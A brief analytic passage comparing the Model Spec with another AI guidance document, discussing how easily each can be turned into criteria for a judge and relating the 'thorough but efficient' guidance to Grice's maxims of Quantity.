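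The Model Spec is closer to a rulebook, and a judge could turn more of it into criteria. For example, it is often easy to check whether a user's request contradicts a developer's instruction. But both documents leave the model to work out what a person is trying to achieve, and neither assigns numerical weights to accuracy, brevity or completeness. The Model Spec says answers should be thorough but efficient. This is close to Grice's two maxims of Quantity, and in both cases the right amount depends on the situation.
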